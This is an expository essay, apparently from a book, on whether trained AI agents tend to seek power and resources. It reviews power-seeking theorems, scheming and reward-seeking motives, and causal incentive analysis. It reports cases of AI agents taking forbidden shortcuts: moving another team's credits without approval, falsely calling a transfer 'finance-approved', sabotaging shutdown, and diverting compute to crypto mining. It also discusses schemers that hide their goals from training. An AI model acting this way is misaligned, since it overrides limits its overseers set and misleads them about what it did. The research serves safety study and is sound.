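His next objection is about how states are counted. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the network. If a Dreamland with nine final states replaces A in the small case above, and B, C and D stay the same, the top reward falls in Dreamland in three quarters of the permutations. By the same reasoning, going there is then optimal for most reward functions.

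Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems can respond in two ways, and that both weaken their case. If they accept the result, designers have an easy fix for agents that resist shutdown. If they reply that an intelligent agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much alike, they can no longer predict what agents will do by counting states, as the original result about shutdown did. The second response seems right, because an agent whose goal is to make discoveries would make none in Dreamland, however many states it had. But this reasoning starts from the agent's goal, which the theorems were meant to do without.

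Thorstad's last objection is that permuting an agent's goal does not show how the agent will behave, because the agent acts on the goal it has. He imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help across the street, rob, blackmail or murder, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange the four values, 18 make a crime his best option. It doesn't follow that he is lucky to be law-abiding, or that adding another crime to the list would make him more dangerous, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Thorstad argues that the same is true of a capable AI system with reasonably good training, citing language models' grasp of morality as support.

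This is his best objection. The count of 18 in 24 is correct, but it is a probability only if every arrangement is equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that some arrangements may be likelier than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

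### What random goals would lead to

The philosopher Gallow used decision theory to ask which choices an agent with randomly selected desires would be more likely to make. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) reports Gallow's conclusion that random desires bias the agent towards certain choices but guarantee none of them. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds three such biases: towards keeping options open, preserving present desires, and leaving less of the future to chance.

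Gallow finds no similar bias towards survival. Clark quotes him as saying that one should not give "better than even odds" that the agent will make choices that promote its own survival. Turner and colleagues reach a different conclusion about shutdown, but it depends on counting shutdown as a single state. Gallow also doubts that a bias towards open options would lead an agent to disempower people, since doing so might close off some options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

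In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more limited version of the idea. He objects that earlier theorems assume too much about the agent's goals or its surroundings. Turner and colleagues require rewards that add up over time, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares require a world that divides into regions. Tarsney instead uses decision trees, in which the agent's choices and chance events lead to outcomes that the agent values. The agent maximises expected value. To represent ignorance of its goal, he draws the values at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over another and rules out no combination of values.

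He concludes that agents with random goals tend to pursue power, on several definitions of it. But in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goal. Suppose one option brings a fleet of robots and no computers, while another brings computers and no robots. A mathematician and a chemist would disagree about which gives more power, so the claim that agents seek power doesn't predict which one an agent with an unknown goal would choose.

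Tarsney thinks the prediction that agents will seek power improves when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Whatever its goal, an agent can do no better than an option that lets it bring about the outcome it likes best. Few research agents have such an option. They are more likely to have to choose between resources such as a second incubator and another month of processor time.

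### Replies from the defenders

The size of the tendency matters, because a bias of 51 per cent would be of little interest. The first results of Turner and colleagues guaranteed only that at least half of the reward functions in each orbit favour the action with more options. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised that figure in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In a small environment with one shutdown state and three other states where the agent can stay, at least three quarters of every orbit favours avoiding shutdown. They suggest that as few as one in a million reward functions might make it best for Pac-Man to die at once. The bias can therefore be close to a certainty where one action leaves vastly more options than another, provided one accepts counting reward functions as a measure of likelihood.

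The same paper extends the results beyond perfectly rational agents to many decision procedures that designers can redirect from one goal to another. Clark notes that Krakovna and Kramár have also argued for a version of the claim that covers goals learned in training.

Another reply is that choosing a good goal may be harder than Thorstad supposes. Turner and colleagues say that even designers who try may struggle to find a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner went much further in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), where he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, and put the chance that unaligned AI wipes out humanity within fifty years at about 70 per cent. These forecasts rest on his judgement of how hard it is to specify a goal,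 which his theorems do not measure.

Clark replies that if an agent's goal takes time to achieve, switching the agent off early makes the goal less likely to be achieved. This follows from the goal itself, so the argument doesn't require counting or asking what a random agent would want. Clark concedes that it shows only the direction of the incentive. Without knowing the incentive's size, we can't predict what the agent will do. The argument also assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in correction. An agent unsure of its goal could have reason to welcome an overseer's decision to stop it.

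### A goal that somebody chose

Clark's approach suits a discovery objective better than the permutations do, because developers choose that objective and know roughly what it rewards. In the earlier 52-week example, carrying on with the existing machines at one discovery a week was worth 52 discoveries, asking for more machines was worth 75, and taking them unnoticed was worth 84. With being switched off, which scores zero, there are again four outcomes and 24 ways to arrange the scores. Only one of those arrangements is the actual objective, and it ranks taking the machines first. If the score reliably subtracted ten discoveries for taking machines without approval, asking would score higher, 75 to 74.

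Knowing the goal therefore removes the uncertainty that Gallow and Tarsney write about, but the incentive to have more equipment may well be stronger for this goal than for a random one. In most fields, laboratories or computers raise a discovery score, whereas a goal picked at random might give no value to laboratories.

The third theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares is more useful here than any of the results on permutations, because it compares what an agent gains by taking resources from a place with how much the agent cares about that place. Suppose a discovery agent values leaving a neighbouring laboratory alone as much as it values five discoveries. That protects the laboratory as long as taking its equipment would add fewer than five discoveries. But the objective has no finishing point, so the gain from taking the equipment can grow as the agent gets better at using it, while the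 value of leaving the laboratory alone stays at five. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ended by saying it was not yet clear how to build a highly capable machine that pursues a simple goal, such as curing cancer, without giving it any incentive to amass resources.

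## How training turns a score into behaviour

The theorems describe agents that already have a goal, and the 52-week calculation assumed that the goal was the discovery score. Developers cannot write a goal directly into a neural network, so they adjust its internal numbers, called weights, in whichever direction tends to raise the score. The goal the network ends up with, if any, depends on what those adjustments strengthened.

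### What reward strengthens

Suppose the antibiotic agent can order tests during training through its own account or through another group's, which allows more tests. It uses the other group's account with probability p, and a single weight determines p. Runs through its own account earn an average reward of R₁, and runs through the other account earn R₂. A common family of training algorithms, called policy-gradient methods, then changes the weight on average in proportion to

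p(1 − p)(R₂ − R₁)

If the rewards are 3 and 4, this comes to 0.25 when the agent uses the other account half the time, and to about 0.01 when it does so once in a hundred runs. If it never does so, the result is zero, so training can't strengthen a choice the agent never makes, however much reward it would have brought.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) generalises from this kind of mechanism, arguing that reward strengthens whatever processing led up to it and that the agent has no general tendency to end up caring about the reward itself. He imagines a person training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its processing concerns rubbish and bins, so each press strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later learn that the button changes its behaviour. But it has never acted to get the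 button pressed, so training has not strengthened any tendency to seize the button.

Turner argues that selecting agents that earn a lot of reward need not produce agents that aim for reward. His first reason is that evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce creatures that aim for it. His second is that if clearing rubbish always brings reward, selecting for reward is equally selecting for clearing rubbish. The second reason is better because it doesn't depend on an analogy.

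Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of their surroundings. Some other algorithms have been proven to eventually find the policy with the highest reward. By his account, such an algorithm would send an agent across the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug, but the proof requires conditions that real agents can't meet, such as trying every action. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern disagrees, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

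Turner also said that he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model, which is now the usual case. Starting from a language model weakens his argument, because the robot began with no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about reward and about machines that pursue it.

Who is right may not matter much for resource acquisition. An agent that cares about antibiotics has as much use for 500 extra tests as one that cares about its score. Even the robot could have a reason to take control of the button. Turner quotes his colleague Quintin Pope's suggestion that an AI might do this to stop people from changing its values.

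### Reinforced, reasoned out or imitated

An agent may seek resources because doing so earned reward in training. In one experiment that Thorstad cites, an agent learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. A research agent could learn to collect processors if runs with more of them tended to score higher, and could keep collecting them even when a task needed none. An agent can learn this only from training tasks in which it can get extra resources and sometimes does.

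An agent may also work out for itself that a resource would help. It might see what the password in the shared folder would let it do, even if it had never come across a password in training. Omohundro and Bostrom had this kind of reasoning in mind. The agent needs an aim and some ability to plan, but it doesn't need to have been rewarded for taking anything before.

A language model can ask for more resources by imitating text, without having an aim or a plan. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a large amount of text, a stage called pretraining. The text includes grant applications, business plans and stories about computers that escape from their makers. If the model writes a request for more machines, and a program around it carries out what it writes, the program can order them.

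The three kinds of agent behave differently when the situation changes. Once it has all the tests it can use, an agent that reasons about usefulness has no reason to get more, while one with a learned habit may keep acquiring them. An imitator depends more on the character the prompt suggests, so rewording the instructions could affect it more than enlarging the budget. Real systems probably mix all three, since reinforcement learning can strengthen a plan that the model first produced by imitation.

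### What a trained system may be after

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, starts from the principle that training tends to leave a system with motives that produce behaviour that gets those motives selected. Several different motives can do this equally well. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that systems that behave almost identically in training can behave very differently in use, depending on their motives.

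Developers hope that an agent will be motivated to do its assigned task, including respecting limits that nobody wrote down. An agent with this motive does best in training when the score matches what the developers meant. But if the antibiotic score also counts compounds that only appear to kill bacteria because the samples were contaminated, an agent that contaminates its samples scores higher than an honest one, and training reinforces that behaviour.

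If many different tasks have such loopholes, the single aim of getting as much reward as possible in the present episode can lead an agent to exploit all of them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that such aims are plausible because they are simple and work across all of training. An agent with this aim would take extra machines if they raised its score before the episode ended. In the earlier calculation, an agent scored after 15 weeks would therefore leave the machines alone, but one scored after a year would have a reason to take them.

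An episode can be longer than a single session. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines it roughly as the period over which training actively pushes a system to do well. Redwood counts all the actions that share a reward as one episode, and these may come from several separate conversations. An agent that works in short sessions could still have a reason to invest in equipment if its reward depended on the whole project.

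The analysis also describes an agent that seeks the return on its current action, meaning the discounted sum of all later rewards. Language-model training usually gives one reward at the end of an episode, so this agent behaves exactly like one that seeks reward for the episode. The two can behave differently if rewards arrive at several points, or if the algorithm caps how far each action can change the weights. Redwood thinks agents of this type may be less likely to seize control, because they have less reason to coordinate their separate actions, but it calls this argument fragile and takes little comfort from it. The difference is probably small for an agent acquiring laboratory equipment, since the return on its first step towards getting a machine includes the later reward.

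A system might instead seek to stay in use. Developers could encourage this motive by removing systems that visibly chase reward. In what Redwood calls an honest test, developers truthfully offer a system full control of its weights and training inside an isolated computer. If it believes the offer, a system that cares only about immediate reward should accept and set its reward to the maximum. A system that cares about being deployed would decline, because it expects the developers to withdraw any system that accepts. If the developers discard every system that accepts and train again, they may eventually get one that declines because it wants to be deployed.

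Other goals extend beyond the episode. Carlsmith calls an AI a "schemer" if it performs well in training to gain power later. He estimates about a 25 per cent chance that ordinary training on varied, long, real-world tasks would produce a schemer, given a somewhat better than human-level system that pursues goals coherently and knows how it is trained. His main reason is that a very wide range of long-term goals would motivate a system to perform well in training, while the other goals that lead to good performance are much more specific.

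This resembles the counting of reward functions in the power-seeking theorems, and Carlsmith recognises that counting goals can mislead if training pushes against schemers. Schemers have to work out why performing well serves their goal, and this extra reasoning may reduce their reward. Before a system understands its training, a long-term goal also reduces its reward whenever the goal leads it to sacrifice performance in the current episode. Carlsmith suggests using shorter tasks, or testing systems intensively on difficult cases before they understand how they are trained. Redwood adds that reasoning which never changes behaviour in training may gradually disappear.

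Training on episodes that affect each other can also select against goals that extend beyond the episode. Suppose one copy of a model does a task and another copy earns reward for grading it accurately. A grader that covers for the other copy's mistakes out of loyalty loses reward, so training weakens the loyalty unless the model learns to hide it until it matters. If the episodes never interact, loyalty to other copies doesn't reduce reward and may survive. Pretraining might even produce this loyalty, because people usually write about an AI model as one character, however many copies are running.

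Which of these motives an agent has should affect whether it takes machines without permission in the following two cases. In the first, the machines raise its reward for the episode, but the developers later find out and withdraw that reward. In the second, the machines add nothing to its present reward, but nobody notices and the machines remain available for years.

| What the agent pursues | More reward now, withdrawal later | No reward now, machines for years |
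|---|---|---|
| The assigned task, with its unstated limits | Leaves them | Leaves them |
| Reward within the episode | Takes them | Leaves them |
| Staying in use | Leaves them | Takes them only if they help it stay in use |
| A goal beyond the episode | Leaves them unless they are worth more to the goal than staying in use | Takes them if they serve the goal |

These are pure cases, and Redwood Research expects real systems to have mixed motives. A system could combine a strong interest in immediate reward with a slight interest in long-term power, and pursue power when doing so sacrifices almost no immediate reward. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that systems whose motives start out unambitious may develop longer-term ones during use, for example through notes and context that copies share. Researchers have also found that training a system on a narrow type of misconduct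 can lead it to misbehave on unrelated tasks. Most of this is reasoning about what training is likely to favour, and few experiments so far can distinguish one motive from another.

### Goals that fit the training record

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, applied the power-seeking theorems to trained agents. They defined the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's actions in training would have been the best available.

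Developers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels that always had a coin at the end. That training was consistent with two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. When they tested the agent with the coin somewhere else, it went to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

The training record contains no evidence about rewards in situations that never arose. Krakovna and Kramar could therefore rearrange those rewards, much as Turner and colleagues had rearranged all of them. They put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down leads to a final state whose reward the agent collects once, while carrying on leads to states it can revisit indefinitely.

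Suppose shutting down is best under one of the compatible goals. If the final state and a revisitable state swap rewards, the agent can collect the larger reward again and again, so carrying on becomes better. The swap works if the expected discounted number of visits to the state is more than one:

V = E[Σ γ^(t−1) · 1(sₜ = s)] > 1

The sum runs over future steps t, and the term 1(sₜ = s) is one when the agent is in state s and zero otherwise. If the agent arrives at the first step and stays, V is 10 when γ is 0.9. If it arrives at step 30 and stays, V is about 0.47 and the swap may fail. Raising γ to 0.99 increases V for the same 30-step case to about 75, so more distant states count for agents that look further ahead.

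If the swap works for n states, every compatible goal that favours shutdown corresponds to n others that favour carrying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With three such states, the minimum is three quarters, the same share as in the earlier example with four final states.

Krakovna and Kramar turn that fraction into a probability by assuming that the agent learns a goal and that training is equally likely to pick any compatible goal. The CoinRun agent gives some reason to doubt the second assumption, because it kept doing what had worked before instead of attaching arbitrary values to places it had never seen. If some compatible goals are more likely than others, training could still favour a dangerous one, but the fraction n/(n + 1) would no longer measure how likely that is.

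The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions, no negative rewards, a high enough γ, and that the agent can't return from the new situation to any situation it met in training. The last assumption fits a research agent badly, because an agent that finds a colleague's password can close the file and return to its usual tests.

The result also covers only shutdown. Every other action counts as avoiding it, including continuing with the assigned work. We therefore can't infer from the theorem whether the agent would ask for more machines, take them or manage with what it has.

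### Asking models and watching them act

Early tests of these tendencies in language models consisted mostly of questions. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write 154 sets of test items. In one item, the model read that its company planned to overhaul it, perhaps erasing its memories, and had to say whether it felt fine about the plan. The researchers also varied how much reinforcement learning from human feedback a model had received. This method trains a second model on people's preferences between answers, and that model then supplies the reward.

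More human feedback made models more likely to object to being shut down and to choose answers that favoured survival and power. Evan Hubinger, a co-author, called the results some of the most concrete evidence then available that models were becoming more agentic in potentially concerning ways. Models trained without this feedback gave similar answers, though usually less strongly, and the tendency grew with model size. The researchers concluded that models had learned some of this reasoning from human text, which supports the idea that models can learn to seek resources by imitating people.

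The same study gives reasons to doubt these answers. After training on human feedback, its largest model confidently and falsely claimed to have internet access and to be able to see images. The largest models also matched the user's stated view in more than 90 per cent of answers to questions about philosophy and language research. If a model is wrong about its own abilities and tends to agree with the user, its answers are weak evidence of what it would do with a laboratory.

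InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark by Yufei He and colleagues, was designed to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. These models are usually compared with models trained on human feedback, although both methods use reinforcement learning. The methods differ mainly in where the reward comes from, since a program can check a mathematical answer but people have to judge whether a reply is helpful. Finished models also differ in size, data and developer, so a difference in behaviour between the two groups may not come from the reward. Perez and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing versions of one model.

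Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, rate InstrumentalEval as only moderately realistic and say it mixes what models can do with what they tend to do. They add that in prompted tests generally, a model may realise it is being tested or may be playing the part the prompt suggests. In one set of experiments, models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, but a later analysis traced much of this to ambiguous instructions.

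In their own test, published in May 2026, ten newer models worked on ordinary office and computing tasks with real tools. Each of the seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules forbade in most versions. In one task, the agent had to submit a training job before a deadline and could use an account that had a higher processor quota but wasn't assigned to it. In another, it had to cover a shortfall in a cloud-computing budget and could move credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

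Each model did every version of each task three times, with eight versions per task, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The budget task and two others produced 73 of the 86 cases, which leaves at most 13 for the processor-quota task.

Models took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure was available, and in 37 when the researchers blocked that procedure. Telling models that success was critical made no difference. In a version where the rules allowed the shortcut, models used it in about 8 per cent of runs, falling to about half a per cent when it no longer helped with the task. This suggests that the shortcut's usefulness affected their choices, which is consistent with reasoning about means. But because the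 shortcut was allowed in that version, we can learn little about theft from the comparison.

The models often behaved differently under the same pressure. When the official route to a larger budget was blocked, GLM-5.1, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, transferred 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department could resolve the transfer later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

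The tasks were short and the agents couldn't cause lasting harm outside the test, so the 5.1 per cent figure isn't an estimate of how often deployed agents break rules. The test also didn't compare models by training method, so it doesn't answer the question that He and colleagues asked.

### Does skill bring goals with it?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system trained to succeed at long, difficult problems will learn to pursue goals as part of the skill. Suppose an agent is scored on a month-long search for a drug, and its server fails in the second week. Agents that look for another server finish more often than agents that stop, so training strengthens the tendency to get round obstacles, even if developers never add a desire for servers. Over enough varied tasks, the agent may learn to find whatever resources it lacks.

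The argument is plausible, and it explains why training on longer projects could make resource-seeking more common. But it doesn't show how the agent will learn to get past an obstacle. If asking for resources scores better than taking them without permission, the same training would strengthen asking. The conclusion that agents will take resources needs further assumptions about how well developers monitor them and whether the behaviour learned in training carries over to settings where nobody is monitoring.

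Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, holds that machines will have drives such as self-preservation or a desire to dominate only if people build them in. He is right that intelligence alone does not give a machine drives. But the agent that collected keys had no built-in drive to do so, since its training task was to open chests. LeCun could reply that training had built in the tendency by accident. His claim would then hold, but it would be much less reassuring, because developers would have to avoid building in drives they never intended.

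Thorstad is optimistic because he thinks language models understand which means are unacceptable. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, but when he asked whether it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up the research, as in Russell's story, it refused and said that its aim was to end suffering. Thorstad also expects systems trained in a wider range of situations to make fewer mistakes like the key collector's.

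The exchange is good evidence that a capable system need not take its instructions completely literally. It is weaker evidence about how a system would act, because Thorstad named the harmful plan and asked for a verdict on it. An agent in the middle of a long job may come across a useful password without anyone asking whether to use it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that a system can know what honesty means without being motivated by it, though learning such concepts early makes them more likely to shape its motives.

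The trials by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues show that a model can know a rule and still break it. They reviewed the 86 shortcut cases and confirmed 83 as attempts to complete the task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy, or another document that set out the limits, before it took the shortcut. This makes ignorance of the rule a less likely explanation, although opening a document doesn't prove that the model understood it. In another trial, Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". The researchers don't treat such false reports as proof of deliberate deception.

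Thorstad could fairly point to the other 95 per cent of runs, and to the two models that took no shortcuts. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, reminding them of the policy reduced shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4, and giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck had the same effect. Most of the remaining cases came from the budget task, where transferring another team's credits would finish the job at once.

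## Interaction with the world during training and use

Reward can teach the antibiotic agent to use another group's account only if the agent sometimes uses that account in training. Whether it can depends on what developers have connected it to. A model that learns from a fixed dataset changes nothing outside itself. An agent in a closed simulation changes simulated objects, an agent with live software tools can change real files and accounts, and an agent in an automated laboratory can use up reagents. What the system learns also depends on whether these changes affect its later data or reward.

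### From a decision to a grade

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for whether an agent could have a reason to control something. The test uses a causal influence diagram, in which one node stands for the agent's decision, another for its utility (the quantity it maximises) and the rest for things in the world. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. The agent can have an incentive to control X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision to X and on to the utility.

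Take a research agent with a compute quota that it can affect, whose developers grade its findings. The path is

decision → quota → findings → grade

and there is also an arrow straight from the decision to the findings, because the agent does the research. The quota lies on a path to the grade, so an incentive to control it is possible.

The formal definition compares two expected utilities. The agent has an incentive to control X if, for some decision d and under every optimal policy,

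E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here o is what the agent observes before deciding. U(X_d) is the utility the agent would get if X took the value it would have under decision d, while the agent's actual decision still had all its other effects. Suppose the agent makes ten findings with its standard quota and 16 with a doubled one, and that emailing the administrator for the increase takes time in which it could have made one finding. The best policy is to send the email, for a grade of 15. If the agent had spent the time but the quota had stayed the same, the grade would have been 9, so the difference of six comes entirely from the agent's influence over the quota.

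Removing the arrow from the decision to the quota removes the agent's incentive to influence the quota. The administrator could do this by setting the quota before the run and ignoring all emails. A larger quota would still help the agent, so the quota would have what Everitt and colleagues call value of control, but the agent would have no way to increase it. It is difficult to find every route by which the agent could influence the quota. A readable password or a supervisor who raises the quota after reading a persuasive report would restore the arrow.

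Developers could instead stop the quota from affecting the findings, for example by giving every run the same processing power whatever the agent's quota. This works only if the agent can't carry unused quota over to a later run whose findings also count towards the grade.

Removing the arrow from the findings to the grade would leave the agent with no reason to do research. Everitt and colleagues suggest a less drastic change for a system that recommends posts, in which developers reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences instead of for actual clicks. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. For research, developers could similarly grade the agent's plan on the findings that a separate model predicts it would produce at the standard quota. Extra machines would no longer raise the grade. However, the agent would have a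 reason to write plans that the model overrates, and discoveries are much harder to predict than clicks.

Penalising the agent for compute adds an arrow from the quota to the grade but doesn't remove the old path. The diagram therefore still allows an incentive to control the quota, though the agent might now want to keep it small. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot compare the strength of incentives and that its user must know the causal links. They also prove the test works only for a single decision, although choosing a whole policy can count as one.

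*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) points out that different algorithms and ways of training can lead to different diagrams. For example, moving a research system from stored data to a real laboratory adds arrows to its diagram, even if its stated objective stays the same.

### A fixed dataset

Suppose a model learns from 10,000 recorded tests to predict which compounds kill bacteria. Training compares each prediction with the recorded result and adjusts the weights. The predictions don't change the next record or give the model another processor, so the diagram has no arrow from the model's output to any resource. The model may need more data to predict well, but training cannot reinforce acquiring it.

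A system can learn to acquire resources even from a fixed dataset. In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns from logs of what others did and the rewards that followed. If the logs show that technicians who borrowed another group's machine got better results, training can strengthen borrowing in a system that has never used a machine itself. A developer therefore needs to know what a dataset contains as well as whether it is fixed.

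Many datasets are fixed only until the next update. A company that retrains its model every month on data from its users is partly training it on the effects of last month's model.

### Systems that shift their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems whose outputs change their later inputs. A news recommender, for example, can improve its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by making its users more predictable. They call an incentive *hidden* if acting on it would improve the learner's score but the learner behaves as though it were absent. Changing the training method can *reveal* the incentive, so that the learner starts to act on it.

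In one test, a program predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero. The best immediate prediction for both is zero, but whenever the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error and removes the other number's whole variance from the next step's error. If that variance is 1, the program could lower its long-run error by making worse immediate predictions.

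Statisticians call a prediction *performative* if making it changes what it is about, as when a forecast of a bank's failure causes a run on the bank. If D(θ) is the data that results from using a model with settings θ, its average loss in use is

E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it has produced would leave it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other settings would give a lower loss after accounting for their effects on the data. In the two-number test, predicting zero is stable. Predicting just above 0.5 has a lower loss, but ordinary retraining would return the prediction to zero because it treats the data as fixed. Developers who only retrain on new data may therefore never produce the manipulative model, but those who deploy several models and keep the one with the lowest loss may well produce it.

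Krueger and colleagues showed this by adding an outer loop called population-based training, in which several learners train side by side. After a set number of steps, the outer loop replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. Learners often acted on the hidden incentive when trained with the outer loop and a large population, but almost never did so without the outer loop.

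A second test is closer to acquiring a resource. An agent plays repeated rounds against its own previous choice. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now but gains it a full point in the next round, much as an hour spent setting up a machine might bring benefits later. An agent that always cooperates averages zero, and one that always defects averages minus one half. With the discount factor γ set to zero, each agent's own training counted only the present reward, and ordinary agents defected as intended. But the outer loop scored agents on the last round of each interval, and agents that had cooperated in the round before had an advantage. The outer loop copied those agents, so cooperation spread through the population.

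Suppose a laboratory trains 20 research agents to maximise each day's findings and keeps copying the best performers. Each agent is rewarded only for the current day's findings, but the copying favours agents that obtained extra machines last week and can now produce more. Consequence-invariant training, which a later section covers, would have to rule out this kind of selection as well as direct reward.

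Even without an outer loop, a short horizon did not always stop the agent from cooperating. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, with γ again at zero. In three of five runs the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, it tended to be cooperating when it received the benefit of having cooperated before, and the algorithm attributed that benefit to the present action.

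Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets the benefit of its investment. This reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary learners, although cooperation still reached as much as 20 per cent with ten learners and the shortest interval. Context swapping did not work well in their simulated news service, where the outer loop made recommenders more accurate sooner and also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with more than 60 per cent accuracy, which suggests that an incentive can affect stronger systems without affecting weaker ones. The researchers built the shifting audience into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how often real recommenders exploit their users.

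### A closed simulation

In a simulation, the agent's actions have no effect outside the program, but they do affect its observations and reward. Training can therefore reinforce acquiring simulated resources. An agent in a simulated laboratory with a budget may learn that buying a second incubator in the first week leads to more results by the tenth. That lesson would also be useful in a real laboratory.

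What else the agent learns depends on details that the programmer may not have thought important. If nobody in the simulation owns anything, picking up a spare incubator and taking one from the next room are the same action with the same reward, so the agent can't learn the difference. If the programmer added owners, a request form and a penalty for theft, training could reinforce asking for equipment.

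An agent can seek equipment even when equipment isn't part of its score, because the curiosity rewards described earlier can also make new instruments attractive. Krenn and Champion (2026) report in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that agents with this kind of reward can play many computer games without using the game's score.

A simulation is closed only if the computer running it is closed too. If the program leaves a network connection open, the agent is in practice working with live tools.

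### Live software tools

An agent with live tools may be able to run code, call paid services, send messages and use stored passwords. It can complete more jobs within minutes of getting a larger quota. During training, those extra jobs can also raise its reward, so every arrow in the research agent's diagram is present.

In the earlier example of the two accounts, the agent's own account brought an average reward of 3 and the other group's account brought 4. Suppose that the other account usually refuses access, and that a failed attempt wastes a little time and brings 2.9. If every attempt fails, training slightly weakens the habit of trying. If one attempt in eleven succeeds, the average reward for trying is 3, and the successes strengthen the habit as much as the failures weaken it. At any higher success rate, training strengthens the habit overall. This would therefore happen even with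 security that blocks nine intrusions out of ten, unless the developers also penalised the attempts.

Once a developer releases a model and stops changing its weights, gaining extra processors can still affect the data the model receives later in the same session, but it no longer changes what the model does in other sessions. The developer may bring back that influence by training the next version on sessions that ended well. If successful sessions more often involved borrowed accounts, the next version may learn to borrow accounts, even though nobody was rewarding the model during those sessions.

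Training with live tools gives an agent access to real resources before anyone knows what the agent will do. ROME, an agent described in a later section, diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency during its training.

### A physical laboratory

Automated laboratories connect a model to robots. The best-documented recent example, described by Smith, Wong and colleagues in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, used OpenAI's language model GPT-5 and Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston. The project aimed to make a protein more cheaply without growing living cells. The method mixes DNA with cell lysate, the protein-making machinery extracted from bacteria, and adds salts, sugars and other chemicals. The score was the cost of the ingredients per gram of protein.

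GPT-5 began each round by designing experiments for plastic plates with 384 small wells. A checking program rejected designs that used unavailable reagents, forbidden volumes or the wrong controls. Because some designs failed this check, the team generated about twice as many as it needed. Software then turned the accepted designs into instructions for the robots. Robotic arms and a track moved the plates between machines that dispensed liquids, kept the mixtures warm (usually for about 20 hours) and measured how brightly each one glowed. The protein is fluorescent, so the glow showed how much of it each mixture had made.

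The results went back to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote notebook entries with new hypotheses and designed the next round. In many older automated laboratories, the results update a statistical model that picks the next experiment, but Smith and colleagues describe these results as data for GPT-5 to read. They add that the laboratory produced enough data to support reinforcement learning, which would base a reward on a measured cost and strengthen whatever lowered that cost.

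Over six months, the project tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. The best one made the protein at $422 per gram, 40 per cent below the $698 that Smith and colleagues calculated from a 2025 study by Michael Jewett's group. It also made 27 per cent more protein per litre. The comparison relies on Jewett's published figures rather than a side-by-side test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the gains come from one protein and one production system, and that people still had to handle reagents and improve the protocols.

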